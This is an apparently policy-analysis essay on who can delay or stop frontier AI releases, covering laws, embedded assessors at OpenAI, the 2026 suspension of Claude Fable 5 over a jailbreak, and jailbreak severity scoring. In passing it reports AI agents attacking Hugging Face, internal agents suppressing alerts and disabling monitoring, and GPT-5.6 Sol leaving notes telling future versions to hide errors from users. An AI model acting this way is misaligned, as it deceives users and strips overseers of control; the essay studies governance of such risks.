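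A fallback model greatly reduces a customer's losses during a suspension. If a company loses $100,000 a day without its usual model but only $15,000 with a weaker one, a 14-day suspension costs it $210,000 instead of $1.4 million, so it has less reason to press the developer to end the suspension early. But the fallback has to be ready. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, its own apps started new sessions on another model, but existing sessions ended with an error, 9to5Mac reports. Requests from other companies' software also failed, and Anthropic told those companies to switch to another Claude model.

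### The price of keeping records for 30 days

Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Fable 5 as a safeguard, and the burden falls partly on customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic admitted that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers" but defended it as a way to study jailbreaks and stop them from working.

Each extra day of records helps investigators but adds confidential requests that a thief could steal or a court could order Anthropic to hand over. If an attacker spreads her work over 20 days to look harmless, investigators can see all of it with 30 days of records, but only about a third with seven. If a law firm sends 10,000 requests a day, Anthropic holds 300,000 of them at any time under the 30-day rule, compared with 70,000 under a seven-day rule.

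The law firm bears this risk, while much of the benefit goes to strangers whom an attacker might have harmed. If a rival offers an equally good model without retention, the firm has good reason to switch. Anthropic could compensate customers with a lower price, but it would then bear the cost itself. If a rule required every developer to retain data, customers couldn't avoid retention by switching, but their data would still be at risk.

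Customer pressure is a likely reason Anthropic relaxed the retention requirement in September, given its admission in June. For customers who could then use Fable 5.1 without retention, the safeguard had lasted about three months. Anthropic lifted it before its replacement, storage in the customer's own cloud, was ready.

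## Governments and outside assessors

Customers who press a developer usually want it to loosen a safeguard that costs them money. Regulators and outside assessors are the parties most likely to push to keep or strengthen safeguards, on behalf of people who have no contract with the developer. Their influence depends on which of four powers they have: to be informed about a model, to test it, to publish their findings, and to stop it.

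A government office or outside assessor often has some of these powers but not others. An office that receives a developer's incident reports may have no way to check them, and a laboratory that spends weeks testing a model may need the developer's consent before it publishes anything.

| Body | Be informed | Test the model | Publish a finding | Stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can demand documents | Can demand access | Yes, except for trade secrets | Can restrict or withdraw it, but doesn't approve it beforehand |
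| California's attorney general | Can subpoena records | No | Yes, in court papers | Only if a court agrees |
| New York, from January 2027 | Receives incident reports | No | To a limited extent | No |
| US Commerce Department | By agreement | By agreement | Usually with the developer's cooperation | Sometimes, through export controls |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement | Usually with the developer's cooperation | No |
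| Auditors under the White House accord | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Within an agreed scope | Within an agreed scope | Yes, after OpenAI removes confidential information | No |

### What the laws allow

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a government a veto, among the laws that bind American developers. It places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or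 withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of about $68 billion a year, Anthropic's third-quarter rate, the maximum would be roughly $2 billion.

A developer must tell the Commission about such a model within two weeks of learning that it has crossed or will cross the computing threshold. The developer can release the model without waiting for an answer. The Commission's power therefore works best on hosted models, since nobody can recall published weights.

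The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. But the Commission reads the duties for systemic-risk models as covering a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. It is not settled how much the Commission could do about an unreleased model that attacks another company during a test.

California's SB 53 (2025) was the first US law to regulate frontier AI developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), a law firm's note to clients. The year before, the governor had vetoed a bill with stronger safety and testing obligations. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, and to send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use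 of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law gives nobody the power to block a release, so it does little to constrain a developer that follows a weak framework. A vague threshold in the framework also makes a breach harder to prove.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state couldn't have enforced the act's main duties by early December. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped that ban and follows California's approach, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators took up a version that adds a yearly audit by an outside firm. An auditor would find breaches that a state office might miss, but a bad audit wouldn't by itself stop a developer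 from deploying a model.

By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor California appears to have announced a penalty under its frontier AI rules. The main enforcement action so far is the suit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought against OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, and it rests on much older law. His two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test, in a flawed environment, models it knew to be dangerous, Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major laboratory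 has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

The fines in that case are small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. His complaint says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, though many of these incidents may not have been attacks on anyone. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The other remedies matter far more. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could cover training and testing, which a law about releases might not, but it would come long after the harm.

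### Testing by agreement

Government experts test models before release, but only with developers' permission. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute both have voluntary agreements with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites.

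That work is useful, and OpenAI's own testers had missed the flaws. But a developer that disagreed with CAISI about how serious a flaw was could still launch under the agreement. In June 2026, the UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in a brief test, and Anthropic released the model anyway.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

The US government had more influence over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had no formal power to license the model. On 24 June 2026, Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI released it to a small group of partners at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes them as around 20 government-approved organisations, but OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation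 with the government.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said this kind of access process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers and businesses. The company said it had agreed because a short preview looked like the surest way to a broad release within weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI was also working with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases", so it objected more to this form of review than to any government role.

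OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). A White House official disputed reporters' description of this as the government lifting its restrictions. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), citing a 2 June executive order that rules out mandatory licensing or clearance of AI models.

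The official was right about the law, but the request still worked as a temporary veto. Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them, and OpenAI's managers knew this when Lutnick called. Fear of a similar order can't fully explain the delay, since a source told Axios that OpenAI had been consulting the administration before Anthropic's models went offline. The episode shows that a government can delay a frontier model without a statute if the developer expects refusing to have worse consequences. It is unclear what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

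METR also published its evaluation of Sol on 26 June. OpenAI had given it access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards. METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. An assessor under these terms can refuse to endorse a misleading report, but it can't publish a damaging one against the developer's wishes.

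### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack showed the limits of testing a finished model from outside. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and one other researcher investigated the attack and got two days at OpenAI's offices, later extended to six in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

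On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company as part of a wider proposal to slow AI development. Altman said OpenAI would do the same and offered "employee-like access". Nine days later, GovAI, an AI policy research group, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommended that such assessments run continuously, produce detailed public reports at least quarterly, and have a clear route for escalating disagreements.

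On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it has no legal force. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. ITPro reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November.

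| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether monitors would notice | Relevant code, training data, records of training attempts and intermediate versions of models | Staff interviews only with people OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
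| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date | Checkpoints, training attempts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety cases | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Some of this access is new and valuable. Apollo can compare versions of a model at different points in training, which an outsider with only the finished product can't do. This matters because GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. OpenAI had published that finding itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. John Steidley, chief of staff at the AI safety group Palisade Research, points out in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie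 sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that training records can also show whether a developer trained a model specifically to pass a safety test.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. According to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety group, no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policy.

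OpenAI answers that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It has a fair case for vetting outsiders who will see unreleased models. The restriction on conversations is harder to defend, because assessors need to be able to meet employees with serious worries without a manager knowing. Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. The published terms support what the three said about access, though dismissed staff have their own grievances.

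### Disputes, conflicts and publication

Transluce's agreement has the clearest procedure for disputes. Transluce takes a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete report, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. The committee can halt a release, and most outside testers have had no such route to anyone with that power.

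OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which normally restrict people from moving directly between the company and its assessors. Transluce accepts no fee, although OpenAI pays for its computing and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI also approves the individual staff, which lets it exclude a researcher with a conflict of interest or, if it acted in bad faith, a difficult one. Goodfire's position is the most awkward because OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down, according to a report cited by thezvi, and because the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's researchers.

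All four can publish after OpenAI has removed confidential information. Apollo will write two reports, and OpenAI may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it may withhold the evidence behind a finding for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain these limits publicly as an essential part of the deal. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Readers of Apollo's or Transluce's reports could therefore at least see where evidence is missing.

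OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, a principle reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026). This delay is normal for software flaws, because publishing them early helps attackers, but it is less suited to judgements about a model. If an assessor finds that a model deceives its monitors and the developer launches it during the repair period, the public learns about the problem only after the product is in use.

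Mother Jones concluded that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much of it. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its description of the investigation's terms matches what the assessors have published. The assessors were more independent in reaching their conclusions than in choosing their questions.

Anthropic made the promise first but has moved more slowly than OpenAI. TecnoAndroid thought in November that OpenAI was the first company to act on the idea, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published terms for an embedded programme by early December. Anthropic has given outsiders substantial access in other ways. When METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen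 questions. Anthropic and other developers also need not tie such reviews to a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company shared its most capable internal models, and METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically regardless of release dates. Participants again approved which private information became public.

### What an assessor can do without a veto

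None of these assessors can stop a release. An assessor that disagrees with a launch has to persuade somebody who can.

Suppose an embedded assessor concludes that the developer's tests of Heron would miss deliberate deception, and managers plan to launch in ten days. The assessor can ask them to wait. If they refuse, it can take the full evidence to the board's safety committee, which could order a halt the same day. If the committee does nothing, the assessor can publish whatever its contract allows. A bank might then postpone its purchase, or the European Commission might demand documents. All of this depends on timing, and Transluce's six weeks began only in early December, so a model launched before Christmas would reach customers before Transluce could report on it.

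A company's public findings can also help a prosecutor. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that its internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. A careful company might therefore decide to disclose less. Laws that require incident reports reduce that temptation because companies can be penalized for not reporting. These laws would work better if courts treated a prompt, complete report as a reason for leniency.

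### Should a regulator have a veto?

The argument for a statutory veto is that everyone who can now stop a launch would lose something by stopping it. Managers would lose sales, investors would lose value and hosting companies would lose traffic. Most of the harm from a disaster, however, would fall on other people, whose losses a regulator could take into account.

The veto would also have costs. Suppose one of 20 planned launches is dangerous. As in the earlier example, holding the dangerous model until its safeguards improve prevents $2 billion of expected losses, and any hold costs $200 million, so a correct hold is worth $1.8 billion. The regulator catches the dangerous model 60% of the time and wrongly holds 10% of the harmless models. Each review costs $50 million in delay.

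| | Review all 20 models | Review only the 5 most capable, including the dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from catching the dangerous model | $1,080 million | $1,080 million |
| Delay from reviews | $1,000 million | $250 million |
| Harmless models wrongly held | $380 million | $80 million |
| Net result | −$300 million | +$750 million |

A mediocre regulator can therefore be worth having if it reviews few models. Reviewing only five depends on the capability threshold placing the dangerous model among them, and companies have misjudged their models' abilities before. If a disaster would cost the public ten times as much, reviewing all 20 would also be worthwhile, for a net gain of about $10.5 billion.

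The most serious objection to a government veto is that politicians could misuse it. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic partly for criticising it in public, although an appeals court later disagreed about the motive. With a veto over Anthropic's next model, the administration could have punished the company much more severely. Politicians could also misuse a veto by being too lenient. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A governor might therefore not want a regulator to halt either company's main product.

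Politics has influenced deployment decisions even without a government veto in law. The government delayed GPT-5.6 Sol with a request that had no published criteria, deadline or appeal process. A statute could require written reasons based on test results, assign the decision to an agency whose head the president can't easily dismiss, and give the developer a court hearing within days. These rules wouldn't make abuse impossible, but they would give a judge standards for reviewing the decision.

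Critics also expect a regulator to be slow, in an industry where models under six months old can bring in most of a company's revenue. Lawmakers could let a developer launch after 30 days unless the regulator has found a specific danger. But a developer could submit its evidence late or as a mass of unreadable documents, so the 30 days should start only when the submission is complete. Assessors who already work inside the company could shorten the review because they would know the model before the developer submitted its evidence.

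Weak technical capacity is harder to fix. Agencies compete for staff with companies that pay far more, and even specialists like the Hugging Face investigators struggled with the volume of evidence. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows that a small government team can find things a developer missed if it gets early access. The European Commission can also appoint outside experts. If the law required developers to submit a safety case, a regulator could refuse one with a gap in it and wouldn't have to prove the model dangerous itself. Finding the gap also takes expertise, but less than building the tests from scratch.

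On balance, a statutory power to briefly delay the few most capable models seems better than a general licensing system or requests backed by unspoken threats. It would also have to cover training and internal use, because a power over releases alone would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face.

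## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. Officials used export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive American technology, because they had no statutory veto over AI releases. They acted after a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and cloud hosts.

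### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the staff working on its cyber safeguards in the month before the release. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had both helped test those safeguards.

On Thursday, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the Treasury Secretary. Officials then asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down, but the two sides couldn't agree.

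The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

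Anthropic sent technical staff to negotiate. The blogger Willison, citing an Axios report based largely on unnamed sources, listed the company's heads of red-teaming and safeguards among those due to meet Commerce officials. Co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei mostly stayed out of the talks. According to The Next Web's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group* (2026), people close to the talks thought this reduced friction.

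On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5, the public model, worldwide the next day. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days before it went offline for nearly 19 days.

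Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if the government trusted Mythos 5's short list of known users more than Fable 5's classifiers. The bypass alone doesn't easily explain why the order covered Mythos 5, because its users already had permission to do what the bypass unlocked. Officials may also have been worried about foreign access to the underlying model.

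### What each side claimed

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, said Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed a few minor flaws that were already public. It argued that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

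The accounts of the negotiations are less reliable. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* collects the main press reports, most of which rely on unnamed sources.

| Claim | Where it comes from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic's own account, as well as the press | Firm |
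| Jassy passed on the warning himself | Wall Street Journal | Press report; Amazon won't discuss such conversations |
| The government had asked Amazon for its view of the model | Politico | One unnamed source |
| Officials spent nearly 24 hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | Wall Street Journal | Several unnamed officials |
| Anthropic suddenly got 90 minutes to withdraw it, with no earlier word of a security threat | Fortune | One unnamed source who knew Anthropic's position |
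| A group linked to China may already have used the same bypass | Semafor | Evidence unknown; Anthropic disputes it |

The 24-hour and 90-minute figures could both be right if officials set a final deadline after a day of requests. But the two sides' sources disagree about whether Anthropic knew during that day that national security was at stake.

The evidence for Sacks's claim is stronger on the refusal to pull the model than on the refusal to fix it. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull the model, which fits Anthropic's public position that a withdrawal was unjustified. But Anthropic did build a fix during the suspension, and CNAS wrote only that the company "did not immediately" repair the bypass and disable access. If Anthropic had only heard the evidence described aloud, it might reasonably have wanted to see it first, although by Friday evening it had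 reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

After two weeks of testing, Anthropic had better evidence that the bypass was minor. Several less capable models found the same flaws, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In one case Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had an interest in the result. The comparisons cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained, so a more persistent attacker might have got further with the same technique.

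Officials had some reason to worry about that. CNAS notes that the UK institute made early progress against Fable 5, developing a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extending it to longer agent tasks within days. But the institute had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours in April, and no export-control order followed. Fable 5's underlying model was much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, which could justify stricter treatment, but the government published no standard that would explain why it treated the two models differently.

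### Amazon's information

Amazon invested in Anthropic, hosted Fable 5 and tested it. Its shares carried almost no votes, so it couldn't order Anthropic to do anything. It could have removed Fable 5 from its Bedrock catalogue, but customers could still have used the model through Anthropic or another cloud. As a tester, Amazon had only a finding, but the finding mattered more than the investment or the hosting contract because Amazon gave it to officials who could stop the model everywhere.

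Amazon's motives are unclear. It sells its own AI models and might gain from a rival's trouble, but a purely commercial motive is unlikely because the suspension also removed Fable 5 from Amazon's catalogue and threatened the value of its investment shortly before Anthropic's planned listing. Jassy may have believed the model was dangerous.

Other developers' response should depend partly on whether Amazon volunteered the warning. If it did, a developer has to consider that a host with competing products can take a damaging result directly to the cabinet. If officials asked for Amazon's view, the company was acting as an informal government assessor without the conflict disclosures that OpenAI later required of its embedded assessors. The reports are compatible, since officials could have asked a general question and got a more alarming answer than they expected. An Amazon spokesperson told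 Fortune that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks, but wouldn't describe this conversation.

The government first tried persuasion, which failed because Anthropic could refuse. The order removed that option, but Anthropic still had the technical knowledge needed to repair the safeguards. Anthropic also had good reason to settle quickly, because it had filed confidentially for its public share sale and Bove thought the risk of another shutdown could hurt the listing.

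### Why a ban on foreigners stopped everyone

Export controls apply to technology as well as goods. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". Giving it to a programmer from India working in Seattle may therefore be treated like sending it to a customer in India. Greenberg Traurig describes the June order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

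CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order didn't itself require a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. If Anthropic had 100 million foreign users, even a check that identified 99% of them would have left a million with access, in breach of the order.

Business customers made compliance even harder. Greenberg Traurig warns that their requests can come from automated agents and internal tools that pass work to a model without anyone choosing that model. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, including any who might have helped repair the safeguards. Blocking everyone was the only option that evening that clearly complied with the ban.

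The order was also poorly suited to addressing a jailbreak, since an American criminal can use one as easily as a foreign spy. It cut off foreign defenders, including Anthropic's Glasswing partners abroad. Nationality would matter more if officials mainly feared Chinese access. Anthropic said it already blocked use from inside China, but people can disguise their location, so the block would not have ruled out Chinese access.

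Foreign defenders also waited longest for Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its remaining partners, both domestic and international.

### The terms of return

| Term | What Anthropic promised | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier | To block the technique in Amazon's report, which it did in more than 99% of cases | How well it handles different techniques |
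| Early government access | To let officials test major new models and their safeguards before a broad release | How long the tests last, and what happens if officials object |
| Reporting | To tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse | What counts as significant |
| Joint research | To provide dedicated staff and computing power | How much of each |
| Severity scale | To draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners | Who assigns the scores |

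It isn't clear which of these the government demanded. Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg saw, cited Anthropic's progress on security but concerned only Mythos 5. Anthropic described its promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The classifier is the most likely to have been a condition, because Anthropic developed it with the government and it directly addressed the reported bypass.

CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the Commerce Department's own specialists considered the old safeguards strong, although the department had judged them too weak to leave in use.

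Customers bore part of the cost of the fix, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

None of the terms gave the government a formal veto. Early access could still give it more influence, because officials would learn about a model's weaknesses before launch, when a delay is less disruptive than a recall. Officials had also shown that they could take a model offline within a day, so a developer would be reluctant to ignore their objections.

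Anthropic also opened a public channel on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws, for possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls the channel's terms unusually open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. But Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, and the channel covers only cybersecurity. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from such programmes.

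### Scoring a jailbreak

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as an explicit attempt to create a system for AI similar to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security staff already use to rank software flaws.

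An assessor scores four things:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools she already has.
- *Breadth* is how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little work and skill she needs to turn it into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily she can learn the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how easy it is to use.

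Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

By this rule, the Amazon finding was CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparisons were right, because weaker public models could produce the same results. An official who thought the technique could unlock even slightly more than those models could do would score the capability gain at one or higher, and the other three scores would then count. The disagreement would have remained under the scale, but narrowed to a question that testers could investigate by giving the same tasks to other models.

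A developer scoring a jailbreak of its own model has a reason to give it a zero. In June, CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from several developers and assess its severity. Their assessment would be much more convincing than Anthropic's own comparison, but both agencies would need enough skilled staff available at short notice.

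Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools also means its score can fall because another company was careless, even though the public is no safer. Competitor clauses have the same weakness. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research group FAR.AI in July, compared the safeguards of four frontier models under the same attacks. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. If attackers can get a dangerous ability from the model with the weakest safeguards, a jailbreak that unlocks it in another model adds little, so a low score is logical.

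In November, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic helped to found the Forum, but its part in writing the framework is unconfirmed. The Forum's framework also scores four factors, each from zero to three, and combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain again matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating. The Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, since it may still break a company's rules or need an ordinary security fix.

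The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then, so developers still have no finished common scale nearly six months after the suspension. A finished scale would bind the Commerce Department only if the department agreed to use it.

### What an agreed procedure might have changed

A severity scale would probably have helped only if assessors had time to apply it. Anthropic did most of its comparison with other models after the order, and 90 minutes is too short for an outside assessor to repeat that comparison. A short notice period would give testers enough time, but attackers could use a serious jailbreak during the tests.

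A calculation shows when the delay is worth the risk. Suppose a reported jailbreak has a 10% chance of being serious, and three days of testing would settle the question. Withdrawing the model costs its users and developer $20 million a day, and a shutdown takes 19 days to resolve, for a total of $380 million. Officials could also order a partial withdrawal, in which the developer sends all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model during the tests. That costs $2 million a day and prevents 80% of the harm. If the tests show that the jailbreak is serious, a full 19-day shutdown follows.

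| Response | Expected cost if a serious jailbreak does $100 million of harm a day | Expected cost if it does $5 billion of harm a day |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model at once | $380 million | $380 million |
| Leave it unchanged during the tests | 10% × ($300 million + $380 million) = $68 million | 10% × ($15 billion + $380 million) = $1,538 million |
| Restrict cybersecurity requests during the tests | $6 million + 10% × ($60 million + $380 million) = $50 million | $6 million + 10% × ($3 billion + $380 million) = $344 million |

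A fixed notice period would be a mistake in the more dangerous case, because leaving the model unchanged is by far the most harmful choice. The rule should let officials act at once if they have evidence of very severe harm, and require them to test first otherwise. They could use a severity scale to choose the procedure, with CAISI providing a provisional score within a few hours.

Partial withdrawal does best in both columns, but only narrowly when the possible harm is large. If the restriction prevented less than about 78% of the harm in the second case, immediate withdrawal would do better. This is a concern with a jailbreak, because a technique that gets past one classifier may also get past a stricter version of it. Anthropic could have reduced that risk by using Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 for every request from any account that had recently asked about cybersecurity, but this would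 have annoyed many innocent customers.

Anthropic might also have restricted access by customer, keeping Fable 5 running for organisations it had already vetted, much as Lutnick later allowed with Mythos 5. An order that named abilities or groups of customers would have made this possible on the first evening. The June order named foreign nationals, whom Anthropic could not tell apart from everyone else.

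Officials might have rejected all these options if they believed that a Chinese group was already using the bypass. A procedure couldn't have prevented that decision, but it could have required them to show the evidence to Anthropic or, if it was secret, to a judge or a cleared assessor. Anthropic could then have looked for the same activity in its own records, which it kept for 30 days.

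## Rules for combining several vetoes

When officials suspended Claude Fable 5, no agreement set out who could stop the model, how strong the evidence had to be, or who could restore it. The parties to a release could write such rules in advance. The simplest rule gives a veto to everyone who might have a safety concern, but that rule can make a dangerous model harder to withdraw as well as to release.

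### What a veto protects

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or group who must agree before the status quo can change. Tsebelis developed the theory for governments. As the number of veto players grows, or their aims move further apart, fewer changes are acceptable to all of them. In the European Union's Council of Ministers, for example, every national government could in practice block a law until a 1987 treaty introduced voting by large majorities. Hundreds of laws followed, and the EU completed its single market within five years.

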